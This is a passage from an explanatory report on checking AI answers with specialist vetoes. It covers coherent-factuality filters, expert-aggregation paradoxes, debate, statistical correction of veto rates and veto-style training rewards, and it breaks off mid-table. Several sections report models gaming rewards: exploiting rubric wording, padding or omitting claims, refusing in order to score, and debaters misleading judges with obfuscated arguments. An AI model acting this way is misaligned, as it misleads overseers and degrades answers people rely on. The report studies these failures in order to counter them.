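Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested their filter on competition mathematics problems and on reasoning problems in words. On the mathematics, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of filtered answers were coherently factual, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of answers were. The older filter, which ignores dependencies, missed its targets under the stricter standard, as expected. A simple chain, in which every claim relies on the one before it, kept fewer claims than the graphs at most settings on the mathematics, though it did better on the word problems.

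Coherent answers were also a better starting point for another attempt. When the researchers gave the model its filtered answer and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10–14%, depending on how strict the filter was. With answers from the older filter, it fell only to 17–26%.

However, at the 90% target only 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter. Conclusions are easy to lose because they depend on the most other claims. If each claim in the outage report had an independent 90% chance of passing the cutoff, claim 1 would survive 90% of the time, but claim 4 would survive only 66% of the time (0.9⁴) because all four claims would have to pass.

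The method also needs an answer with a clear line of reasoning. GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long answers with many claims. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because the facts of a life don't follow from one another. An outage report is more like a mathematical solution than a biography, although its steps are seldom strict deductions.

Research published in 2026 is mostly about how to lose fewer good claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that filtering with the original scores can remove up to 60% of true claims when the target is above 90%. Those scores depend on how often a claim recurs when the model answers again, so unusual but correct reasoning scores low. In one solution, all 12 claims were correct, but the filter deleted them all because the model rarely repeated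 the technique. With scores learned from 30 features of the claims and the graph, the filter kept nine.

At a 97% target, the learned scores kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem, 141% more than the 0.73 kept by the original scores. The average solution had 7.3 claims, so most were still lost. The learned scores also rely heavily on a claim's position in the graph. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that this may not work for reasoning that is well structured but wrong, which is what a specialist would need help with.

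*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the filter while the model is still writing. The method scores the risk of the whole argument after each new claim and stops when that risk crosses the cutoff. When the target was for 90% of answers to contain no false claims, it kept 25% to 35% of the claims, depending on the dataset. Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept 80%, and the difference may come partly from the questions and models, since a filter has less to remove when most answers are already right.

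They also tried the opposite goal, keeping every true claim in 90% of answers. This removed only 4% to 10% of the claims and left about one false claim for every two answers. A company with engineers to check the answers might prefer this goal, because the engineers can veto false claims but can't restore true ones they never see.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, extend coherent factuality to science problems. Their program checks each step against physical laws and the steps before it, and has the model try another path if the step fails. They report that on a physics benchmark, the dependency graph alone raised accuracy from 45.8% to 49.2% and scientific validity from 76.8% to 81.1%. It also helped when combined with either the step-by-step checking or the tests against physical laws. But the full program, which combines all three, did worse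 than the same program without the graph (50.1% against 53.1% accuracy, and 91.7% against 92.1% validity), so the graph's value there is doubtful. The paper also gives two different accuracy figures for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, 43.5% and 45.8%.

The filters in all these studies used automatic scores. A company could use the same graphs with engineers' vetoes, but it would have to decide what to do when the engineers' judgments conflict.

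### When experts' decisions contradict one another

Dietrich and List (2007) show in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* that giving each expert the final say in their own field can produce a contradiction, even when every expert is consistent. In their example, a committee considers whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold (a), whether there will be global warming if they are (if a, then b), and whether there will be global warming (b). Half the members are experts on a, and the other half are experts on "if a, then b".

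| | a | If a, then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on a | True | False | False |
| Experts on "if a, then b" | False | True | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

The committee accepts *a* and "if *a*, then *b*" because the relevant experts do, and it rejects *b* because everybody does. But *b* follows from the two claims it accepted.

The same thing could happen with the outage report. Suppose the database engineer accepts claims 1 and 3 but rejects 2 and 4, while the payments engineer accepts claims 2 and 3 but rejects 1 and 4. The network engineer agrees with one of them. If each engineer decides the claim in their own field and the company follows unanimous opinions, it accepts claims 1, 2 and 3 and rejects claim 4. These decisions contradict each other if claims 1 to 3 together imply claim 4.

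Dietrich and List prove that no procedure that meets certain conditions can always avoid such contradictions. The table compares those conditions with specialist review.

| Condition | Meaning | Does specialist review meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure accepts every possible combination of opinions, as long as each person has a consistent opinion on every claim. | No. Engineers judge only the claims in their fields. |
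| Minimal rights | At least two people each decide at least one claim, whether they accept or reject it. | Partly. Engineers can veto a claim, but their silence doesn't confirm it. |
| Unanimity | The group accepts whatever everybody accepts. | Only where everybody gives an opinion, as on a joint panel. |
| Connected claims | Any two claims can come into conflict once the group has settled some others. | Yes for claims 1 to 4, if the first three imply the fourth. |

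Claims 1 and 2 don't conflict by themselves, for example, but nobody can accept both after accepting claim 3 and rejecting claim 4. Adding unrelated claims to the report wouldn't help, because two experts whose own claims are connected in this way are enough to produce the contradiction. Replacing each expert with a team wouldn't help either, even if a team decides a claim only when all its members agree.

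The outage example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's condition about connected claims. Claims 1 to 3 make it likely that the outage began in the database, but they don't prove it, since something in the payment program could have caused the lock. Accepting them and rejecting claim 4 would therefore be surprising but not contradictory. The theorem would apply if the report also contained the claim "if claims 1 to 3 are true, the outage began in the database", and somebody had the right to decide that claim.

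### What a veto commits the company to

Engineers in this scheme can block claims but not establish them. Dietrich and List show that the paradox still arises under this restriction, provided that for each claim, the group must accept either the claim or its negation, because blocking one then forces the group to accept the other. If the database engineer blocks claim 1, the company has to accept that the lock did not last 60 seconds. The engineer could equally block the negation and force the company to accept claim 1.

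Without that requirement, a group can avoid the contradiction by accepting only what all its members accept. Every member then has a veto, and the group respects every unanimous opinion. The group also stays consistent, because each member's opinions are consistent and include everything the group accepts. In the carbon dioxide example, the committee would leave a and "if a, then b" undecided and accept only that b is false.

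The rule works because rejecting a claim here means only declining to accept it, which doesn't commit the group to the opposite. For the same reason, an evaluator can remove any claims the engineers veto from a consistent report without making it inconsistent. A contradiction can appear only if the evaluator adds the opposite of a vetoed claim, for example by keeping claims 1 to 3 and adding that the outage did not begin in the database.

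The evaluator can still record a claim as false when the veto rests on direct evidence, such as a logged 20-second lock. For a conclusion that depends on several fields, the evaluator needs a third verdict, "undecided". The table illustrates this and assumes that a joint panel has considered claim 4.

| Claims 1 to 3 | Panel on claim 4 | Verdict on claim 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All stand | No veto | Stands |
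| All stand | Veto | Undecided until somebody rechecks the premises and the reasoning |
| At least one vetoed | No veto | Undecided, unless the panel has other evidence for it |
| At least one vetoed | Veto | Rejected |

In the second row, if the panel is right and claims 1 to 3 do imply claim 4, at least one of the three must be false. Suppose each had a 0.955 probability of being true after standing, independently of the others. The probability that at least one was false was 1 − 0.955³, or about 13%. Once the engineers know that at least one is false, the probability that any particular one is true drops to about 65%. All three deserve another look, although nobody has vetoed any of them.

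### Combining judgments that leave gaps

A panel that leaves claims undecided will fail to accept some true ones. List (2005), in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, calculates how reliable a group is if it accepts only claims that every member accepts. If each of n members independently recognises a true claim with probability r, the group accepts it with probability rⁿ. With r at 0.9, three people accept a true claim 73% of the time and ten people only 35% of the time. The rule keeps out false claims very well, but a large panel would decide very little. List also notes that people who ask an expert committee for advice usually expect it to take a position.

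A high threshold is a possible compromise. Suppose many reviewers judge all four claims, and the group accepts a claim, or its negation, only if more than three quarters of them do. If every reviewer is consistent, the group cannot accept claims 1 to 3 and the negation of claim 4. For each of these four statements, fewer than a quarter of the reviewers would fail to accept it, so at least one reviewer would have to accept all four and would therefore be inconsistent.

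The argument fails when specialists judge only their own claims. If the evaluator calculates acceptance as a share of all three engineers, each of claims 1 to 3 gets at most one acceptance out of three, and nothing passes. If the evaluator counts only the engineers who gave an opinion, each claim can pass with 100% even if nobody has considered whether the claims fit together.

Dietrich and List describe conditions under which expert rights and unanimity are compatible after all:

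- **Somebody defers to the experts.** An incident manager might adopt each engineer's judgment on that engineer's claim and form a consistent view of the rest. The company can then adopt the manager's view as a whole. It agrees with every expert and includes anything that everybody accepts.
- **Somebody has no opinion outside their own field.** At least one person's opinions must be compatible with whatever the other experts might decide. The experts' own decisions must also be unable to contradict one another, and the group must be free to leave claims open.
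- **The experts' claims are unconnected.** This is rare in practice, and an explanation of an outage connects its claims on purpose.

Specialist review is closest to the second case, since the network engineer needn't have an opinion about database locks. The engineers' decisions on claims 1, 2 and 3 can't contradict one another, because any combination of true and false is possible. A contradiction arises if somebody else has the final say on claim 4 and rejects it after the engineers have accepted the other three.

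If the conflict does arise, the company must choose between following the experts and following the unanimous opinion. Dietrich and List say that for factual claims the choice depends on which is more likely to be right, and they leave that open. The engineers' reasons would help the company decide. If the database engineer rejects claim 4 only because of doubts about claim 2, the payments engineer's opinion should count for more. But if all three reject claim 4 because the first errors came from a router, their agreement is evidence that something is wrong with claims 1 to 3 or with the reasoning.

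### Deriving the conclusion from its premises

Another way to avoid the conflict is to stop asking people about the conclusion. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) traces the idea to a puzzle about courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual obligation and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable if and only if both are true. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the obligation, and the third accepts only the breach. The judges therefore vote two to one against liability, even though a majority accepts each premise and the premises together imply liability.

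In a premise-based procedure, the group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results. List describes a distributed version in which only the people who specialise in a premise vote on it. This is similar to sending claims 1, 2 and 3 to different engineers and deriving claim 4 from their judgments.

He assumes that the conclusion is true exactly when all the premises are, that people make independent mistakes, and that everybody is right more than half the time on each premise. A person who judges each of three premises correctly 80% of the time will recognise that all three are true only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. If people are right about each premise less than about 79% of the time, a group voting directly on the conclusion becomes less likely to recognise a true one as it grows. A large group that votes on each premise instead will get all the premises and the conclusion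 right with a probability approaching 100%.

Specialising helps if it makes people accurate enough to compensate for having fewer votes on each premise. List finds that when 51 people judge three premises, 17 specialists per premise beat all 51 non-specialists if specialising raises individual accuracy from 60% to more than 66.8%. If the non-specialists are already 75% accurate, the specialists must be more than 87.8% accurate.

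A similar calculation works for the company, even with only three engineers. If all three judged every premise with 80% accuracy, the majority would be right about a given premise 89.6% of the time. A single specialist would have to be more accurate than that, which is plausible for an engineer with access to the right log but less so for one relying on memory.

Engineers who only veto are also much better at letting true claims stand than at catching false ones. When each engineer vetoes 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones, three engineers let three true premises stand 86% of the time. If one premise is false, they still let all three stand 0.4 × 0.95² = 36% of the time, and the evaluator then derives claim 4 from a false premise.

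List assumes that a false premise makes the conclusion false. This needs changing for the outage report because claim 4 could be true for reasons other than claim 1. A veto on claim 1 should therefore leave claim 4 undecided.

### Who chooses the premises

The result of a premise-based procedure can depend on which claims count as premises. In List's example, three experts consider whether particle pollution in a city is above a limit (p), whether residents have a higher risk of respiratory disease if it is (if p, then q), and whether residents do have a higher risk (q). The first expert accepts all three claims, the second accepts only p, and the third accepts only "if p, then q". Each row of the table uses these opinions.

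| Procedure | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on every claim | True | True | False |
| Premises are p and "if p, then q" | True | True | True |
| Premises are p and q | True | False | False |
| Premises are "if p, then q" and q | False | True | False |
| First expert judges p, second judges "if p, then q" | True | False | False |
| Accept only what all three accept | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

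The choice of specialists also matters. If the third expert judged "if p, then q" instead of the second, the distributed procedure would accept q. List warns that people could manipulate the outcome through either choice.

The AI system under evaluation wrote the argument in the outage report, so it chose the premises. It may argue from facts that engineers can't fault and leave out the doubtful step. Before seeing any vetoes, an evaluator should therefore ask whether the premises, if true, would establish the conclusion. Claims 1 to 3 wouldn't be enough if the payment program had caused the lock. The evaluator could add the premise "nothing outside the database caused the lock" and send it to both the database and payments engineers.

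### Wrong answers in which every claim stands

An answer can be unsound even if every separate claim is judged correctly. The split may have lost a link such as "because", or the original argument may have lacked a valid one. The evaluator can state the link as a separate claim, such as "If claims 1 to 3 are true, the outage began in the database." Annotators in the study by Rubin-Toles and colleagues did something similar when they judged whether each claim would be true if all its ancestors were. Engineers could judge claim 4 this way without first agreeing on whether claims 1 to 3 are true.

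An answer can also mislead by leaving out facts. Suppose a failing router had been slowing payments for an hour before the lock. A report that describes only the lock, the resent requests and the full link may be entirely true and still lead the company to repair the wrong component.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in experiments with debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. In the experiments, people played the debaters. Each round focused on one claim, so a dishonest debater could use correct claims to create a false impression, and the honest one had no false claim to attack. The researchers added a question about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said in that round. An evaluator could similarly ask a joint panel whether the database is the most likely cause,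 given all the claims that stand. The panel would need to know about the router, so it should be allowed to bring in facts that the report leaves out.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The hardest case is a long argument with a false step that nobody can find, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

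Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be very hard to factor. A mathematical test can prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this picks a number X and makes two claims: no such factor is smaller than X, and none is larger. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could see that the honest proof is easier to check. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about an iceberg, where they could build false arguments that looked much like honest ones.

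A debater can build them by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything, without needing to know which ones are false.

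Vetoes offer little protection against such an argument. Suppose it has 100 claims, one of them false, and specialists catch 60% of false claims and wrongly veto 2% of true ones. They would veto 2.6 claims on average, compared with 2.0 in an argument with no false claims, which is far too small a difference to tell the two apart. If the specialists had time to check only 20 randomly chosen claims, they would catch the false one 12% of the time. The catch rate could also be far below 60%, because nobody can recognise the false claim as false.

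Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on this kind of checking only if an argument is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. They also point out that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check. An engineer might know from experience that database locks don't cause outages like this one, yet find nothing wrong with claims 1, 2 or 3. A procedure that derives claim 4 from its premises would not use that knowledge. If the engineer could object to claim 4 directly, the claim would at least become undecided.

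*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies this problem as the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of an ideal, fully expanded argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it as an open research question.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers one reply, a new protocol in which one AI system, the prover, breaks a problem into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating a flaw. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

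An honest prover needs a stable argument, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the conclusion. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including true ones, because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. This supports leaving a conclusion undecided when it depends on a long chain of steps that all have to be right. But this is a mathematical result about AI debaters, so it doesn't show that engineers could estimate the steps' probabilities well.

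Sometimes the company can avoid the argument by replaying the outage on a test copy of the service without the database lock. If payments still fail, the lock was not necessary for the failure, regardless of which step of the report was wrong.

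## Measuring and training a system with vetoes

A verdict on one outage report helps the company decide whether to act on that report. To decide whether to keep using the system, the company needs to know how often the system's claims are true across many reports. The share of claims that engineers veto doesn't measure this directly, because engineers miss some false claims and veto some true ones.

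### From the veto rate to the share of true claims

Let p be the share of the system's claims that are true, and v the share that specialists veto. They veto a share f of the true claims and a share s of the false ones, so

v = pf + (1 − p)s,

and solving for p gives

p = (s − v)/(s − f).

Suppose specialists examine 1,000 claims and veto 105 of them, so v is 0.105. With the running example's catch rate s of 0.60 and false-veto rate of 0.05, the share of true claims p is 0.495/0.55 = 0.90. If s is actually 0.50, the same 105 vetoes imply that p is about 0.88.

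The uncorrected share of standing claims, 89.5%, is nearly right here only because the 45 true claims that specialists vetoed almost balance the 40 false ones they missed. If half of a system's claims were false, 67.5% would still stand at the same error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI judges and shows that the uncorrected share overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of very accurate ones. With the error rates in this example, the change from overstating to understating comes when 89% of claims are true.

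Rogan and Gladen derived the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Jain and colleagues use the same relation in their regression for AI judges, but with the formula, the evaluator measures s and f separately.

The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, measures how well vetoes separate false claims from true ones. The formula divides by this difference, so it is undefined when the difference is zero and magnifies every error when the difference is small. Overstating v by one percentage point lowers the estimate by 1.8 points when s is 0.60, but by 10 points when s is 0.15.

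The formula can also give an impossible estimate. If specialists vetoed only 3% of claims, less than their false-veto rate, it would put p at 104%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often items from different peer reviewers are similar, and sets negative rates to zero. An evaluator of claims would similarly cap p at 100%.

### Planting claims with known answers

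The evaluator can estimate s and f by mixing claims already known to be true or false in with the system's own, without marking them. For the payments engineer, these could be statements about the program's time limits, some correct and some with a number changed.

It is tempting to plant mostly errors, as the DeepFact researchers did for a different purpose, with 120 false sentences and 23 true ones. That would be the wrong mix here. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in this notation is

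[v(1 − v)/n + (1 − p)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + p² f(1 − f)/m₁] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of the system's claims, m₀ the number of planted false claims and m₁ the number of planted true ones. When 90% of claims are true, a mistake in f matters nine times as much as an equal mistake in s, because f applies to nine times as many claims. With 1,000 independent claims, the DeepFact mix would give the estimate a standard deviation of 7.7 points. The same 143 planted claims, divided into 29 false and 114 true, would reduce it to 4.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten known items of each kind, then using the rough rates to choose the mix.

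Planting more claims doesn't help if the false ones are easier to spot than the system's own errors. If specialists catch 80% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the formula's estimate is only 0.55/0.75, or 73%, of the true error rate. A system with 10% false claims appears to have 7%, and one with 50% appears to have 37%. Planting real errors from earlier reports would reduce this problem, as long as the specialists haven't seen them before.

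An evaluator can avoid planting errors by investigating a random sample of the system's claims more thoroughly after the specialists have judged them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes such a check on claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Experts who didn't know the verifier's verdict reviewed 100 of these claims and found five wrong, including one that gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

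The sample included extra claims that a second AI judge had disputed. Of these, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of randomly chosen claims. After weighting the two groups by their real sizes, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Evaluating vetoes would also require sampling the vetoed claims. In the running example, 95.5% of standing claims and 43% of vetoed ones are true, so the overall share of true claims is 0.895 × 0.955 + 0.105 × 0.43 = 0.90. This calculation doesn't require s or f, but someone must be able to tell whether the sampled claims are true, which may be impossible for the questions elimination labels are meant for.

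### Comparing two systems

Measuring s and f once and reusing them for every system would save a lot of work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of true claims changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when those error rates change.

He had AI judges mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the uncorrected judgments put it 12 to 13 points behind, depending on the judge. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 22 to 33 points behind. The 95% intervals excluded the true difference because the judges were much worse at recognising Gemma 3's errors than Qwen 2.5's. For one judge, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and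 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for one judge then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method starts from a sample of each model's answers with known labels and uses the AI judgments only to refine the result. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

The same problem could affect specialists. A payments engineer may easily catch mistakes from a system that writes clumsily but miss those from a system that writes like an experienced colleague. An evaluator should therefore plant claims in each system's style and measure s and f separately for each system.

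### How much 1,000 claims are worth

Because errors tend to cluster, claims from one answer are not independent evidence. Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between vetoes on two claims from the same answer. With 50 answers of 20 claims each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 claims carry the information of 1,000/4.8, or about 208, independent ones. Even if the evaluator knows s and f exactly, the margin of error on the share of true claims grows from 3.5 points to 7.6.

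The 0.2 is illustrative, but similar correlations occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when AI models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 observations were equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. These treat an answer as a single piece of evidence when its claims all agree, and are close to ordinary standard errors when its claims are unrelated. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, including when questions are clustered. Fifty answers are well below that. The paper favours a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly.

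Clusters can also form around people. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design effect to texts by the same author, because a model may handle one person's writing better than another's. Similarly, an engineer who misunderstands a rule will misjudge every claim about it. Separate answers can also share errors, as in the cardiology study, where two answers contained the wrong heart-rate threshold.

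An evaluator who can afford 1,000 judgments gets more information by drawing a few claims from each of many answers:

| Answers | Claims judged in each | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 208 |
| 200 | 5 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last design measures the system best but can't give a verdict on any one answer, because specialists see only one claim from each.

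Drawing one claim per answer also gives short answers too much weight if the goal is to estimate the share of all claims that are true. Suppose one answer has 5 claims, all true, and another has 45, of which 36 are true. Averaging the two answers' accuracy rates gives 90%, but only 41 of the 50 claims (82%) are true. The evaluator can draw every claim with equal probability or weight the results by the number of claims in each answer.

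Readers also need to know what the evaluator counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which testers reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. They had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate a user's chance of getting a harmful response from that figure. Similarly, the share of answers with a veto can differ from the share of claims with a veto.

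### What survives from the multiple-choice estimator

The guarantees of Yin and colleagues' multiple-choice estimator depend on a uniform random draw, a single right option and independent questions. The table shows what happens to these three conditions when answers are split into claims.

| Multiple-choice estimator | Claims |
|---|---|
| The random draw prevents people from choosing what to judge. | This survives, but only for claims that have a specialist. |
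| The format supplies the correction factor, K − 1. | This is lost. The evaluator has to measure s and f. |
| The estimate is unbiased. | This holds only if the evaluator knows s and f exactly. If planted claims supply them, the bias disappears as their number grows, provided they are as hard to judge as real ones. |
| Error bounds hold for any number of questions. | Similar bounds hold for known s and f, if the evaluator counts independent answers. |
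| Questions with ordinary labels are a fair sample. | This is lost, because specialists can confirm some claims more easily than others. |

The simplest bound of Yin and colleagues still holds with 1/(s − f) in place of K − 1. For 1,000 claims, each from a different answer, it puts the estimate within 7.8 points of the truth with 95% certainty. For 50 answers, it allows an error of 35 points however many claims each contains, so the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful.

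The number of weak judgments needed to match one strong judgment also changes. In the running example, about 3.5 judged claims provide as much information as one claim whose truth the evaluator knows. But the evaluator can't combine the vetoes with whatever claims the engineers happened to confirm, because those are probably the easy ones. The evaluator would instead need a random sample of thoroughly checked claims.

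### Rewards that one failure reduces to zero

The search programs described earlier used elimination labels to choose between workflows, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score to change the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

As with the workflows, correcting the score doesn't change how answers rank, as long as s and f are the same for every answer. It also doesn't change the training signal under GRPO, a common method that rescales rewards within each group. How a reward combines separate judgments matters much more.

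If a reward is the average of many judgments, a model can make up for a serious error by doing well on easy points. A veto-style reward prevents this. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, define it as

reward = r × c₁ × c₂ × …,

where r is the share of all criteria that an answer meets, and each c is 1 if the answer meets a particular critical criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An outage report that meets nine of ten criteria normally gets 0.9. If the tenth is critical, for instance that the report must not recommend deleting valid payments, the reward is 0.

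In CARE, an AI judge creates the critical criteria during training. It compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1 and looks for ways the model has exploited the wording of a criterion. For example, when a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the criterion required only that the output be a script, and the model returned Python code. The judge then added a critical criterion that ruled out programming scripts.

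Li and colleagues tested the veto on a small model, using only the part of CARE that repairs exploited criteria. When they replaced the veto with a weighted average, scores fell on every benchmark, from 82.9 to 80.8 on an instruction-following test and from 5.3 to 3.4 on a set of difficult user requests. They also warn that a veto amplifies the effect of a mistaken criterion. When the reference answers were removed, human reviewers agreed with 67.1% of the judge's decisions, down from 99.1%. The model's instruction-following score then dropped to 77.4, below the 81.2 it reached with ordinary criteria and no vetoes.

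*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly softer rule for questions about images. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Across 15 benchmarks, models trained this way averaged 77.7% to 78.2%, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for models rewarded only for the final answer. The main results don't show how much of the improvement came from the zero rule, because the method also changes how a program checks criteria and what the judge can see. For both methods, the researchers reported scores from the training checkpoint that did best on these benchmarks, so both sets of scores are probably a little too high.

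*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which lists common mistakes for each image question. If the judge confirms that a response makes one of them, the response loses its credit for both the final answer and the criteria it met.

### Scoring higher and answering worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly training on an ordinary sum can go wrong. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give medical advice, using an AI judge and a weighted checklist. Its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which tested whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required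 that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9.

Their remedy sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what to do next. An answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the main results for the medical model.

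| Training | Physicians' criteria | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One judgment of the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

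Grouping helped, but the trained model still scored well below the untrained one on the physicians' criteria. Partial credit and a single overall judgment (the last two rows) worked about as well, which weakens the case for strict vetoes. The damage seems to come from scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results. It also depends on the subject, since the same kind of training improved creative and other writing.

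In all of these studies, AI judges apply written criteria, even where physicians wrote them. A specialist's veto instead applies to a claim that the model chose to make, and may rest on a log or a setting that no criterion covers. Vetoes are also far more expensive. The medical training used 64 prompts, eight answers to each and 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. Having specialists check five claims per answer would cost about $5.8 million at $7.50 per claim, the rate in the fact-checking study described earlier. In practice, a company would probably train an AI judge to imitate its engineers' vetoes, and the model could then exploit that judge's mistakes as well.

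False vetoes would also do harm, as they do under the any-veto rule. At a false-veto rate of 5% per claim, an answer with 20 true claims would lose its whole reward 64% of the time. That would fall to about 10% if only two critical claims could reduce the reward to zero.

### How a model can score better without improving

Even an accurate veto reward may teach a model to avoid claims. Suppose a report's reward is 1 unless the engineer vetoes its one critical claim. A report gets 0.95 on average if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, but a report that omits the claim always gets 1.

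Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this effect with an AI judge in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. Their main reward for long answers was 1 only if the judge found support for every claim, minus up to 0.2 for thin answers. They trained one version of the model on its final answer alone and another on its answer plus a summary of its reasoning. The table shows the results for a small model on biographies and on a broader set of factual questions. The third column of figures is the product of the first two.

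| Questions and training | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Biographies, answer judged | 5.2 | 52.2% | 2.7 |
| Biographies, answer and summary judged | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 |
| Broader questions, before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 |
| Broader questions, answer judged | 11.2 | 96.2% | 10.8 |
| Broader questions, answer and summary judged | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 |

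In three of the four cases, training gave readers fewer true statements, although a larger share of the statements was true. The share of biographies with no false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but the model refused about 30% of these questions, and each refusal counted as fully correct. Refusing may well be better than inventing a biography, but the 44% doesn't mean the model learned to write accurate ones.

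Rewarding a model only for the share of its claims that are true doesn't always make it say less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), this reward raised the share by 24.7 points, and the model also produced more supported facts. But some were irrelevant, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

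Judges can also give credit to vague answers. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether this varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave it credit. Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted the content the criterion required, leaving the general statements. One AI judge still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and a newer one in 69.8%.

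Specialists' vetoes could reward vagueness in the same way, because a specialist wouldn't veto the claim that a table was locked "for a while" even if the lock lasted only 20 seconds.

A model in training may gain reward most easily by making claims that nobody can judge. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if an AI judge finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, so a claim that the documents don't address passes. This in effect counts unjudged claims as standing, and a model could exploit it by making claims about things that leave no evidence.

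The table sets out which of these tactics researchers have observed. None of the evidence comes from training with specialists' vetoes.

| Tactic | Evidence | What it suggests for specialist vetoes | Counter-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
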